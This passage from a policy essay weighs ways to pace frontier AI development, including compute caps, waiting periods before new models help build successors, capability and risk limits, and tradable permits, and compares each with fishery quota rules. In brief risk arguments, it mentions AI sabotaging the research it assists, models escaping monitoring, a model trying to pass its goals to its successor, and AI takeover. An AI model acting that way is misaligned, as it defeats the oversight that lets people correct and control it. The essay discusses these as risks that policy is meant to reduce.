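Much depends on what counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set three tests for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, companies should not be able to avoid the limit by relabeling their projects, and experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given project. Counting everything an AI company does would pass all three tests, but it would leave no exception for safety research or serving customers. Westover and Sheffield allow such exceptions, and in doubtful cases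 they would rather count a harmless project than miss one that speeds up AI progress.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested that developers spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research that they publish, which would leave at most 5 percent for everything else. Raising the minimum for customers to 100 percent would amount to a pause, since developers would have no compute left to train new models.

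Developers would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, so regulators would not need to judge which projects were really about safety. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would be paying for work that its competitors could also use. But developers might keep their best code out of experiments they had to publish, which would make the research less relevant to their real systems. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5 percent of compute, so that little would be lost if companies misused all of it, and raise the minimum as the rules improved.

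The minimum for customers has a loophole. An outside company could pay to use a model, generate training data with it and sell the data back to the developer. To close it, the AI Futures Project wants developers to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

Requiring a minimum amount of compute for safety research would not necessarily slow AI by itself, because a developer could take that compute from customers rather than from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two options. New capabilities arrive later if the compute comes from capabilities research, but on the same dates as before if it comes from customers.

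In Gan's model, the extra safety research helps even without a delay. In the main example, moving compute from customers to safety research early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The best rule that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. But the model has a deadline for every capability milestone, which rules out a long slowdown. In Gan's earlier model, which had no such deadlines, much slower development brought the chance of catastrophe down to 6 percent.

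### Making new models wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in late November, sets out five principles for a law on frontier AI. One would limit how quickly AI can help build its successors. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wants to stop AI systems from building their successors without human involvement or understanding, but still allow routine help such as writing code to filter data.

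Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait that could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has also delayed pretraining its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" and that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work.

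The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate what these measures would do. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays for the two waiting periods:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
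| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei's description may still be fair for a company that has to release its next product six weeks late.

All these figures are model outputs, with a wide range of possible results around the medians. They assume that AI will increasingly automate AI research. The estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait also assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

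In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) got results similar to Lifland's. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's.

An invented example shows how a two-month wait can cause a delay of more than two months. Suppose that each new model takes six months of research at the starting speed, and that each one doubles the speed of research once the developer may use it. The models would then be ready in these months:

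| Model | No wait | Two-month wait | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Second | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Third | 10.5 | 12.5 | 2 |
| Fourth | 11.3 | 14 | 2.8 |
| Fifth | 11.6 | 15 | 3.4 |

The second model arrives only one month late because research continues with older AI during the wait. Later models would have followed one another within weeks, so keeping each one out of the laboratory for two months causes longer and longer delays. If new models did not speed up research, the wait would delay nothing. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, since people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming have less reason to object.

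In August the group had suggested a longer wait of about nine months. It also argued that waiting periods would probably let the public use new models before those models helped build their successors, and would delay the point at which AI becomes capable of sabotaging the research it helps with.

A fishery could similarly ban new gear for a few seasons. A ban on circle hooks, for example, would have slowed sablefish crews for a while, but they could still have hired more people or set more of the old hooks. A developer under a waiting period could also hire more researchers or give more compute to its older models.

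Lifland and a colleague compare the two kinds of limit in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026). They rate compute caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has longer-term benefits.

### A percentage cap and more chips

Owners who could fish on fewer days spent more on their boats and crews. A developer under a percentage cap can respond in much the same way, by buying more chips:

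compute for capabilities research = cap × total compute

A cap that cuts capabilities research from 66 percent of a company's compute to 15 percent reduces its research compute by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute doubles every year, its research compute returns to the old level in a little over two years. If the total triples every year, this takes about 16 months. At any date, the company has less research compute than it would have had without the cap, but that compute grows at the same percentage rate as before.

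The cap might also lead developers to buy chips they otherwise wouldn't. Under a 15 percent cap, a company needs 100 new chips to get 15 more for research. This is an expensive way to expand research unless customers pay to use the other 85. Developers would then have another reason to compete for customers, since the company with the most business could also do the most research.

But chips take time to get. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the larger an expansion of compute, the longer it takes to go from planning a project to deploying the result. Buying chips is therefore a less serious problem for a cap intended to last only a year or so, like Larsen and Dean's, than for a permanent one. For longer use, the AI Futures Project suggests that the government measure models' capabilities and adjust the minimum shares accordingly.

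A government could also limit each developer to a fixed amount of research compute, for instance through permits, tradable or not. New chips would not increase the allowance, but developers could still find ways to get more out of the compute they were allowed.

### A compute limit and better algorithms

Better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with less compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. The value of a given amount of compute therefore depends on both:

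effective compute = compute × efficiency of the algorithms

If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a developer whose compute fell by a factor of 4.4 would regain its old effective compute in about ten months. To cancel the improvement, a regulator would have to lower a 15 percent cap to 2.5 percent after one year and 0.4 percent after two, even if nobody bought more chips.

Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that this problem is serious. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from better algorithms. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records. A limit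 of 10²⁶ operations per model would not have stopped Anthropic from training those models.

Developers can also move compute to more productive kinds of training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* notes that training models to reason often adds more capability per operation than other work done after pretraining. Training compute also does not measure the abilities a model gains from tools such as web search. Leicht understands that limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but thinks they seem "fairly easy to game".

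Supporters of a cap can reply that developers need compute to find better algorithms. Larsen and Dean would count experiments on algorithms and data, and the AI agents that help run them, as capabilities research. Their cap would therefore slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as the training of new models. A limit that covered only the largest training runs would not restrict those experiments.

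How much this helps depends on how closely algorithmic progress follows compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models a close link. It measures capability by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take people. In the model, compute raises capability directly and also pays for the experiments that improve algorithms. In simplified form, where a and b are fixed numbers:

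growth of algorithmic efficiency = b × growth of compute

growth of capability = a × (growth of compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency) = a × (1 + b) × growth of compute

Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of capability. A percentage cap instead reduces research compute once and then lets it grow at the old rate. If the model is right, such a cap would delay progress but not slow it permanently.

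The paper itself calls the close link between algorithms and compute contestable. It also assumes that better algorithms can't drive an intelligence explosion with little or no new hardware. Such an explosion is one of the main things supporters of pacing worry about, so their best answer to the problem of better algorithms leaves out part of the danger.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute went into developing 36 pretraining innovations that contributed to Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of the time. Barnett found that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow this kind of innovation dramatically. But among innovations that needed a lot of compute, the amount needed was doubling every year, so a fixed cap would rule out more of them over time.

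A cap might also make new algorithms less useful. Many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so part of the measured gain in efficiency comes from the growth in compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large run four times as efficient. If compute stopped growing, algorithms would improve more slowly than a figure like sixfold implies. Davidson thinks the difference is probably small but says companies would need to publish more data to settle the question.

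Together, these studies suggest that a broad compute cap could delay AI for a year or two but would become less reliable the longer it lasted. Canada's halibut fleet took about ten years to increase its catching power tenfold under a cap on licenses. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, they would achieve a tenfold gain in under 16 months.

### Limiting how capable models may be

The AI rule most like a catch limit would restrict how capable a model may be. More chips or better algorithms might help a developer reach the limit more cheaply, but not go past it. Larsen and Dean point out that any rule that slows AI must reduce the inputs to development or make developers use them less efficiently. That applies to a capability limit too, but developers would choose what to cut, as halibut quota holders do.

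A limit on capability could also reduce the reward for coming first. If no developer could exceed the limit before a set date, reaching it a month early would give a company only a month's lead. A compute limit does not restrict leads in this way. But a capability limit would be the same for every developer, so it could not be divided into individual shares the way fishery managers divide a catch limit.

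Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed something close to this in November 2026. His proposal uses pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which falls as the model improves. As Kaplan describes it, each developer would adopt a series of common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models.

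Better algorithms and more chips both lower pretraining loss, so a developer couldn't use either to get around a limit on it. But pretraining is followed by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. This can greatly improve its abilities without changing its pretraining loss. Radar Digital gives scores from Kaplan's post on Anthropic's own capability index. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. These comparisons are imperfect because the companies measure loss on different data and the tests used different settings.

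A limit on loss alone could therefore encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that this could create new safety risks. Anthropic instead proposes combining tests of what finished models can do, whether they can escape monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI they already do.

Developers may also exceed a limit on capability by accident. Halibut crews can weigh their fish as they go, but a developer may not know how capable a model is until after training it. The AI Futures Project wants companies to prepare for surprises, including a training run that produces a more capable model than anyone expected. The developer could lock such a model away, but it would still know how to build another.

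### Limiting the risk

All the limits described so far aim to reduce risk indirectly, by slowing progress. The AI Futures Project also proposed limiting risk directly. Outside experts with the same access as an employee would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period will cause a catastrophe. The government would then set a maximum, such as a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month. The closest fishing rule is the dockside safety check on crab boats.

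The 1 percent figure comes from an example with three frontier developers. At full speed, AI would go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything in a year and a half, with a 75 percent chance that it takes over. That works out to a risk of about 2.5 percent a month for each company. The AI Futures Project supposes that good regulation could lower the total risk to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies that each ran a risk of 1 percent a month would reach that total in about 17 months.

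The group admits that this maximum is enormously high. For comparison, it cites a US aviation standard that allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. But the group thinks even 1 percent a month might be hard to achieve when AI is changing so quickly.

A risk limit has several advantages over a compute cap. A cap at a constant percentage adds most of its extra time early, while AI is less capable, but extra time is more useful later, when the dangers are greater and more capable AI can help with safety research. A risk limit would let companies move faster when they had good evidence of safety and slow them down when the danger rose. It would also encourage more specific precautions. For example, if a company caught a model trying to pass its goals on to its successor, the company would have a reason to stop using that model instead of just training the next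 one more slowly.

Effort substitution is also less of a problem under a risk limit. A developer that gets around a compute cap by using better algorithms defeats the cap's purpose. A developer looking for the cheapest way to comply with a risk limit might monitor its models more closely or use a safer but less efficient design, and either would help. But it might also find it cheaper to persuade the assessors than to reduce the danger.

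The AI Futures Project acknowledges that problem. The system would need competent assessors who could resist pressure from companies, and a government could use their judgments to punish a company it disliked. A compute cap is harder to abuse this way because it sets the same percentage for everyone. Companies might also concentrate on lowering next month's risk and neglect research that takes years.

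In August, the group called a risk limit its best guess at the ideal system but warned that such a limit would take longer to prepare. Lifland now cites a more recent post in which the group argues that risk limits are not the right way to pace AI at present. Amodei favors blocking models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland agrees that the government should have the power to block dangerous models but expects disputes over individual decisions, because the science of assessing risk is still immature.

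The think tank IFP suggests a narrower approach. The government would set thresholds in advance for which kinds of automated AI research were too dangerous. If companies reached one, the government would encourage them to move staff and compute to serving customers, developing new applications or researching safety. The policy would not slow anyone down before then, and even afterwards AI might improve much faster than it does today.

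All risk limits depend on assessments that can go out of date, as many crab boats' stability letters had. AI changes far faster than crab boats do, so the AI Futures Project wants each assessment to include an estimate of the danger of models that a company has not yet trained.

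## Who would get the shares, and could they sell them?

If regulators set a divisible limit on AI research, such as a yearly amount of compute, they would also have to decide who may use how much of it. In the halibut fishery, the government gave quota to boat owners for free, while deckhands who wanted some had to buy it.

### Who received the halibut

Shares went to people who had owned or leased a boat that landed halibut in 1988, 1989 or 1990. The government added up each person's landings in their best five years from 1984 to 1990 and issued one quota share for every pound, according to the Alaska Commercial Fisheries Entry Commission's *Changes Under Alaska's Halibut IFQ Program, 1995-1996*. An owner who landed 5,000 pounds in each of five years received 25,000 shares, while one who fished only once and landed 800 pounds received 800.

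Many recipients fished only now and then. The Alaska Commercial Fisheries Entry Commission (1996) found that 2,378 people received quota in Southeast Alaska, though an average of 1,635 permit holders a year had landed halibut there from 1990 to 1994. According to the FAO, halibut brought in less than a quarter of the owners' revenue between 1984 and 1990.

Deckhands received no shares, however long they had fished. Some of the people left out sued, and a federal appeals court reviewed the government's reasons in *Alliance Against IFQs v. Brown* (9th Cir. 1996). The government said that owners had invested in boats and bore the financial risk. It also knew how much each boat had landed, but would have had trouble documenting each crew member's share. The Secretary of Commerce added that too much investment in boats had caused the fishery's problems, so the shares should go to the people who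 decided whether to invest, which in effect rewarded the owners whose spending had shortened the season.

One plaintiff had fished for halibut almost every year from 1975 to 1987 and again in 1992, but received no quota because of three years spent fishing for salmon. The judges thought some recipients had probably never fished and had bought boats for the tax benefits. They upheld the rule because the government had a rational basis for it, but called the case "troubling".

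The gift was large. In 1995, quota for a medium-sized boat in the central Gulf of Alaska sold for about $7.23 per pound of that year's allowance. The buyer got that year's fish and the same share of every later catch. An owner whose quota allowed 20,000 pounds could sell it for about $145,000, and a deckhand from the same boat would have had to pay that much to buy the same amount. At $7 a pound, quota for the 37.5 million pounds the fleet landed in an average year after the change would have been worth about $260 million. This is a rough figure, since the price would have fallen if many owners had sold at once.

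Only the first owners received this windfall. Later buyers had to pay in advance for much of the profit they expected to make.

### Fewer boats and fewer jobs

By 2010, the number of people holding halibut quota had fallen from 4,829 to 2,772, and the number of halibut boats from 2,057 to 1,090, according to DiCosimo's *Design Features of a Catch Share Plan for Commercial Halibut and Sablefish*. The figure of 2,057 boats probably dates from the start of the quota program rather than the derby years, because Hughes and Woodley put the derby fleet at 3,450 boats.

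The council intended some of this. It wanted fewer and more profitable boats, and much of the derby fleet had existed only because of the race. But deck jobs also disappeared with each boat that left.

The crab fleet shrank faster, from about 243 boats to 78. At five or six people per boat, that means 800 to 1,000 fewer jobs, although some of those jobs had lasted only days or weeks a year. A study cited in *How Have Catch Shares Been Allocated?* (Lynham 2012) found that fewer people worked in the crab fisheries after the change but the total hours worked stayed about the same, so each person worked more on average.

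Crab captains received 3 percent of the original quota, and ordinary deckhands again received none. Processors received shares of their own, and boat owners had to deliver about 90 percent of their allowance to companies that held matching processor shares. This protected companies that had built plants for the derby rush, but it left boats with fewer buyers to choose from and made it harder for new processors to enter the business. If governments limited AI research, cloud companies that had built data centers for a faster race might ask for similar protection.

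Public money also helped shrink the crab fleet. Shortly before quotas began, the government lent the industry about $97 million to buy out 25 boats, and the remaining fishermen had to repay the loan through a fee on their catch.

### What it cost to protect small boats

The halibut council worried that a few large companies would buy up the fishery. *Big Business Take Over of US Fisheries*, a 1995 campaign paper, describes something like this in the East Coast clam fishery, which had adopted quotas five years earlier. According to the paper, small firms received too little quota to continue as before and could not borrow money to buy more, and some ended up fishing for a fee for wealthier quota owners.

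To prevent this, the council put low limits on how much quota one person could hold. It also tied each share to an area and a class of boat, so the owner of a large boat could not normally buy small-boat quota and fish it. Owners of ordinary catcher boats could lease out only 10 percent of their quota a year. The council put allocations of less than 20,000 pounds of fish into blocks that owners could not split. A person could hold two blocks in an area, or one block plus as much unblocked quota as the other limits allowed.

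The market put a price on these blocks. In Southeast Alaska in 1995, small-boat quota sold for these average prices per pound of allowance:

| Type of quota | Price | Compared with unblocked quota |
|---|---|---|
| Unblocked | $7.97 | |
| Blocked | $6.76 | 15% less |
| Blocks of less than 1,000 pounds | $5.85 | 27% less |

Buyers paid less for quota that they could not freely combine. The price difference roughly measures how much the rule reduced efficiency, although the prices are averages from a single year and the sales may have differed in other ways.

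Some blocks were too small to be worth a trip. In Southeast Alaska, the smallest boats caught 68 percent of their allowance in 1995, while medium-sized boats caught 91 percent. The council let people merge blocks if the combined block was no larger than 1,000 pounds, but few did, and in December 1996 it raised the limit to 3,000 pounds.

The rules slowed consolidation but didn't stop it. In the four main areas, the number of quota holders fell by 17 to 20 percent in two years. Crew members bought quota, and by the end of 1996 they held between 3 and 12 percent of it in each area where quota had changed hands. DiCosimo notes that the council later eased many of the restrictions.

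### The race for catch history

Quotas can affect a fishery before they begin. If owners expect their shares to depend on past landings, each fish they catch now also gives them a claim to future fish. Lynham calls this a race for catch history.

Halibut prices suggest how strong the temptation could have been. Each qualifying pound earned one quota share, and a share for medium-sized boats in Southeast Alaska sold for about $1.17 in 1995. In the last derby years, boats received an average of $2.17 a pound for the fish, in 2015 dollars. An owner who knew the formula in advance could have expected an extra pound to be worth at least 50% more than the fish alone, if other owners did not respond the same way.

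The council saw this danger and did not count landings after 1990, the year it began work on the plan, although the final rule came out only in November 1993. In an environmental study quoted by the Ninth Circuit, the council explained that counting 1991 would have drawn in more boats and encouraged "extreme fishing methods". The judges thought the three-year gap was close to unreasonable but accepted that a later cutoff would have encouraged the overfishing and overinvestment that the program was meant to reduce.

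Iceland did the opposite. In 1984 it gave boats that fished for cod and other bottom fish quotas based on their catches in the previous three years. The next year, parliament let owners choose a limit on fishing effort instead, to keep enough political support, according to the FAO. Lynham reports that from 1985 to 1987, a boat that chose this option could gain a larger quota share for later by landing a lot of fish. Some boats could therefore keep racing under a program meant to end the race. Parliament made the option less attractive in 1988 and, according to the FAO, abolished it in 1990. Lynham describes the incentive but does not say how much more fish these boats caught because of it.

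The response may be weaker than the theory predicts. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, David Bevan could not recall Canadian owners investing in bigger boats to gain a larger quota, and he considered doing so risky. But an owner can also build a catch history by fishing harder with the same boat, which is less risky.

US officials have sometimes closed a fishery to newcomers while they worked on new rules. *Fisheries Off West Coast States* (2007), an emergency rule from the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), barred boats from any part of the Pacific whiting fishery where they had no record. NMFS extended the ban that November, warning that new boats could cause serious problems. The longer-term limit that followed was a stopgap until individual quotas or cooperatives were ready, according to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Limited Entry Program for the Non-Tribal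 Sectors of the Pacific Whiting Fishery* (2008).

### A compute cap without shares

Governments could avoid the quarrel over shares by capping the industry's research compute and letting developers use it on a first-come, first-served basis. That would create a derby. Suppose the cap is 1,200 units a year and there are four developers:

| Research compute used per month | How long the cap lasts | What each developer gets |
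|---|---|---|
| 25 units each | 12 months | 300 units |
| 50 units by one developer, 25 by each of the others | 9.6 months | 480 units for the fast one, 240 for the others |
| 50 units each | 6 months | 300 units |
| 250 units each | About 5 weeks | 300 units |

The first developer to speed up gains 180 units, and the other three lose 60 each. Once all four have sped up, each is back to 300 units but needs many more chips to use those units in time.

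Less would be wasted than in a fishery, since developers could use the chips to serve customers for the rest of the year. But the cap would make AI research more dangerous if it squeezed a year's work into five weeks and left little time to study one model before building the next. If each developer had its own 300 units, it would not get more by using them faster, although it might still hurry to be first.

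The AI Futures Project's compute caps avoid this problem because each company's limit is a percentage of its own compute. But the percentage still determines how much research each company may do. Under a 15 percent cap, a company with 1,000 units of compute may use 150 for capabilities research, and one with 100 units may use 15. The largest company keeps its lead, and the industry's total allowance grows with every new data center. To hold that total constant, governments would have to divide it among the companies.

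### Four ways to divide it

Lynham compiled a database of 158 large fisheries with tradable quotas, and 91 percent of them allocated at least part of the quota based on past catches. Auctions played some role in 30 percent and equal shares in 7 percent. None of the main allocation methods in the database rewards a good safety record, but AI regulators could add one that does.

| Basis for the shares | Racing before the start date | Newcomers | Concentration of power |
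|---|---|---|---|
| Past use of compute | Strong, unless the qualifying period is already over | Must buy from established companies | Preserves the present ranking |
| Equal shares | A rush to qualify, but no reward for using more after that | Depends on who counts as a developer | Low at first, but sales could raise it |
| Auction | Little reason to build up a record | Open to anyone with enough money | Favors the richest bidders |
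| Safety record | A race to look safe | Have no record to show | Gives the assessors much of the power |

Past use would probably be the easiest basis to agree on, because the companies the law needs to restrain would receive the most shares. It is also the most dangerous if governments announce it too early. Suppose three developers each use 100 units for research in the qualifying year and will later share a cap of 150, so each can expect 50. If one doubles its research to 200 units, it will account for half the total and receive 75. If all three double their research, they will still receive 50 each, but the law will have sped up AI research before the cap takes effect.

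The halibut council solved this by basing shares on years that were already over. For AI, the open letter of July 2026 may have alerted developers that limits could come, so the first half of 2026 is probably the latest safe period to use. But compute use changes much faster than fish landings, and a company that grew quickly afterwards would have the same complaint as the fishermen who started in 1991.

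Basing shares on past use would also penalize restraint. Anthropic could lose part of its future share by delaying its next model if the qualifying period included the delay. One criterion for AI policy in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from August 2026, is that it should not put cautious developers at a systematic disadvantage, as shares based on recent research would.

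Shares based on past research would also be hard to calculate. Alaska had landing records for halibut boats, but AI companies have no common method of counting past research compute. A company would also gain by describing other work as research, whereas under a percentage cap it gains by describing capabilities research as something else.

Equal shares have caused the least trouble in fisheries. None of the 11 fisheries in Lynham's database that used them later revised the allocation, compared with 41 percent of those that used catch history and 52 percent of those that used auctions. But equal shares mostly went to fleets whose boats already had similar catches. AI developers differ greatly in size, and the largest would fight an equal division. Regulators would also have to stop a company from registering two subsidiaries as separate developers. Equal shares could also narrow the gap between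 rivals, which, by the reasoning of Armstrong and colleagues, could tempt them to take more risks.

The same quarrel could arise between countries. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, includes an international cap on robot and compute production. A commentary, *Plan A by AI 2040*, predicts that China and the United States would disagree about how to divide the robots. A limit per person would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to one based on how many robots each country already had.

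An auction gives developers the least reason to race before the start date, since past research brings no extra permits. It also lets newcomers in and gives the public the windfall that went to halibut boat owners, who received their shares free. But fisheries have had mixed results with auctions. Estonia auctioned only a tenth of its quota, and the bigger, more profitable boats bought more of it. The government ended the auctions under industry pressure. Russia's auctions raised money for the state but left fishing companies less profitable and deeper in debt, and may have encouraged illegal fishing.

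Chile gave newcomers a regular chance to buy shares. In some fisheries it auctioned 90 or 100 percent of the catch limit, and each share then shrank by a tenth of its original size every year for ten years. The government re-auctioned what it took back. A similar rule for compute would let newcomers bid every year, while no developer would lose a large part of its allowance at once.

If regulators could measure safety well, basing shares on it would lead companies to race to improve safety before the start date. In a slightly similar arrangement, the government reserves 20 percent of the catch limit in British Columbia's trawl fishery for programs with public aims, including sustainable fishing and fair treatment of crews. But a new AI company would have no safety record, and an established one might become better at passing assessments than at preventing accidents. As with a risk limit,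 officials could also favor a company they liked.

No method does well on all three criteria. Giving out shares based on past use, measured over a period that has already ended, could get a program started with the big developers' support. Auctioning a small part of the shares each year could then open the program to others. Lynham cites an argument that a similar mix can work better in fisheries too.

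### Permits that depend on risk

Two proposals from 2026 would create permits that AI companies could trade, as polluters trade permits to emit carbon. The first is Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, which the World Economic Forum published in February as the author's own view. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, partly by their size, and cap the total compute for those runs in each period. Developers would need permits, which Christoph expects governments to auction.

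The number of permits would depend on both compute and risk:

permits needed = compute used × risk multiplier

Independent evaluators would help set the multiplier. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute. With strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8, the developer needs 80 permits. With weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5, it needs 150. If a permit costs $1 million, better safeguards save $70 million, so the developer gains by adding them as long as they cost less than that. (The numbers are invented, since Christoph gives none.)

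Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system. Christoph wants to make obeying the rules cheaper than evading them, without watching every run as it happens. The auctions would also raise money for evaluation and auditing in countries that lack them.

Unlike a halibut quota, the multiplier would make a developer pay for some of the danger to others. But it weakens the cap. If the regulator issues 600 permits, developers can use 400 units when every multiplier is 1.5 and 750 units when every multiplier is 0.8. The increase is reasonable if the models have become safer, but if the evaluators are wrong, the industry does almost twice as much risky training. The regulator could prevent this by reducing the number of permits as multipliers fell, but then the industry as a whole could not train more by improving its safeguards.

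Carbon emissions are also better suited to permit trading than AI risk is. A ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, so regulators care mainly about the total. But a single badly protected AI model might cause a catastrophe, and a rich developer racing for a very large prize could buy the extra permits. A risk multiplier would therefore need to be combined with a maximum level of risk, above which no permit was valid.

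Christoph acknowledges that compute is not the same as harm and that companies could split large runs into smaller ones to avoid the rules. Christoph also notes that Europe's carbon market issued too many permits at first, and their price crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and covered emissions have fallen by about 47 percent. A supporter of pacing could find this encouraging, but there may be less time to correct mistakes with AI.

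### Allowances for running models

The other proposal, *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026), is meant instead to save energy and help smaller companies and academics compete. Its allowances would cover only running finished models for customers, because Bornstein and Bedi think a cap on all AI development would harm research.

Each company would receive free allowances by this formula:

A = O × B × C

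O is the number of operations the company performs, B is a benchmark for the power needed per operation, and C is an adjustment that is normally 1. The regulator could raise C for a company that uses clean energy or lower it for one that broke the rules the year before.

If a company actually needs E units of power per operation, its allowances cover A ÷ E operations. Suppose two companies each perform 1,000 operations and the benchmark is 0.9, so each receives 900 allowances. The efficient one, with an E of 0.75, needs 750 allowances and can sell the other 150 or save them for a later year. The inefficient one, with an E of 1.2, needs 1,200 and must buy 300.

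Bornstein and Bedi reject equal shares because a company with hundreds of millions of users would have to turn many of them away. They reject auctions because companies might move abroad to avoid the cost.

They also prove that, in their model, trading reduces the amount of computing. Let x be the number of operations, a the cost of each one, b the market price of the right to perform one, and k a number that describes how quickly extra computing improves performance. A company then chooses

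without trading: x = (k ÷ a)^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

with trading: x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

If k is 1, a is 0.01 and b is 0.03, the company performs 10 operations without trading and 5 with it. Trading lowers the number because a company that uses its allowance, even one it got for free, gives up the chance to sell it. The size of the allowance does not appear in the second formula, so in this model a generous allocation makes a company richer but does not change how much computing it does.

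The proof treats the allowance as fixed, but under the proposed formula it grows with O, the company's own use. If regulators update O each year, running more operations now brings a larger allowance later. This would be like a race for catch history, but with no closing date, and the industry's total would have no firm limit unless regulators kept tightening the benchmark. The model also leaves out rivals, so it cannot show what happens when a company values being ahead of them.

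The proposal could even work against pacing. It would make serving customers more expensive and leave training alone, while the AI Futures Project wants developers to shift compute from research to customers. Bornstein and Bedi also point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which developed efficient models while export controls limited its access to chips. That example supports their claim that scarcity encourages efficiency, but it also weakens the case that limiting compute will limit capabilities.

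### Should permits be for sale?

Selling quota let halibut boats leave the fishery with some money and let a few deckhands become owners. An AI company that had fallen behind could similarly sell its research permits and focus on customers. This might slow the race, because in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms put less of their resources into speed when there are fewer of them. But the same sales could leave one company in control of the most capable AI. Concentration in the halibut fishery mainly hurt crews, small owners and fishing towns, while in AI it could take away much of the public's power over the companies.

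Developers might also buy permits just to keep them from rivals. A halibut fisherman has little to gain from buying quota and leaving it unfished, but a developer competing for first place gains whenever a rival has to slow down, so it might outbid a company that would make better use of the permits. Regulators could let unused permits expire and limit how many one company may hold. If the limit were 30 percent, at least four companies would have to hold permits for all of them to be used. As with blocked halibut quota, such limits would probably lower the price of permits and keep some from the companies that could use them most efficiently.

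*AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project describes as a recommendation rather than a prediction, accepts a freer market. Governments would cap the production of compute and robots, auction permits and let holders trade them. They would pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that this spreads the income but leaves ownership with a small group. Deckhands would have done better under such a system than under the halibut program, but they still would not have owned any quota.

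Governments should also be careful about promising a fixed amount of compute. When New Zealand introduced quotas in 1986, it had to reduce the catch in some fisheries and tried to buy back quota from fishermen through an auction. They asked such high prices that the auction achieved only about a quarter of the cuts. The government then offered fixed prices, threatened to cut quotas without payment, and finally made some cuts across the board. Lynham cites an estimate that the buybacks cost more than the reductions were worth. A permit for a percentage of the cap, like a halibut share, would let regulators lower the cap without buying anything back.

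Buying out a whole developer would be even harder. The crab buyback removed boats from the fishery, but if a government paid an AI company to stop its research, the researchers could join a competitor and take what they knew with them.

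## Could developers share the prize by agreement, as fishing cooperatives did?

Alaska's halibut fleet fished its first season under quotas about five years after work on the quota plan began. Four companies that fished for Pacific whiting, by contrast, divided their catch among themselves in one afternoon. They could do this because the government had already limited their combined catch and decided who could take part. AI developers have no such limit and no fixed list of participants, and some of their customers have sued four of them, alleging that they agreed to slow down.

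### Four companies and one afternoon

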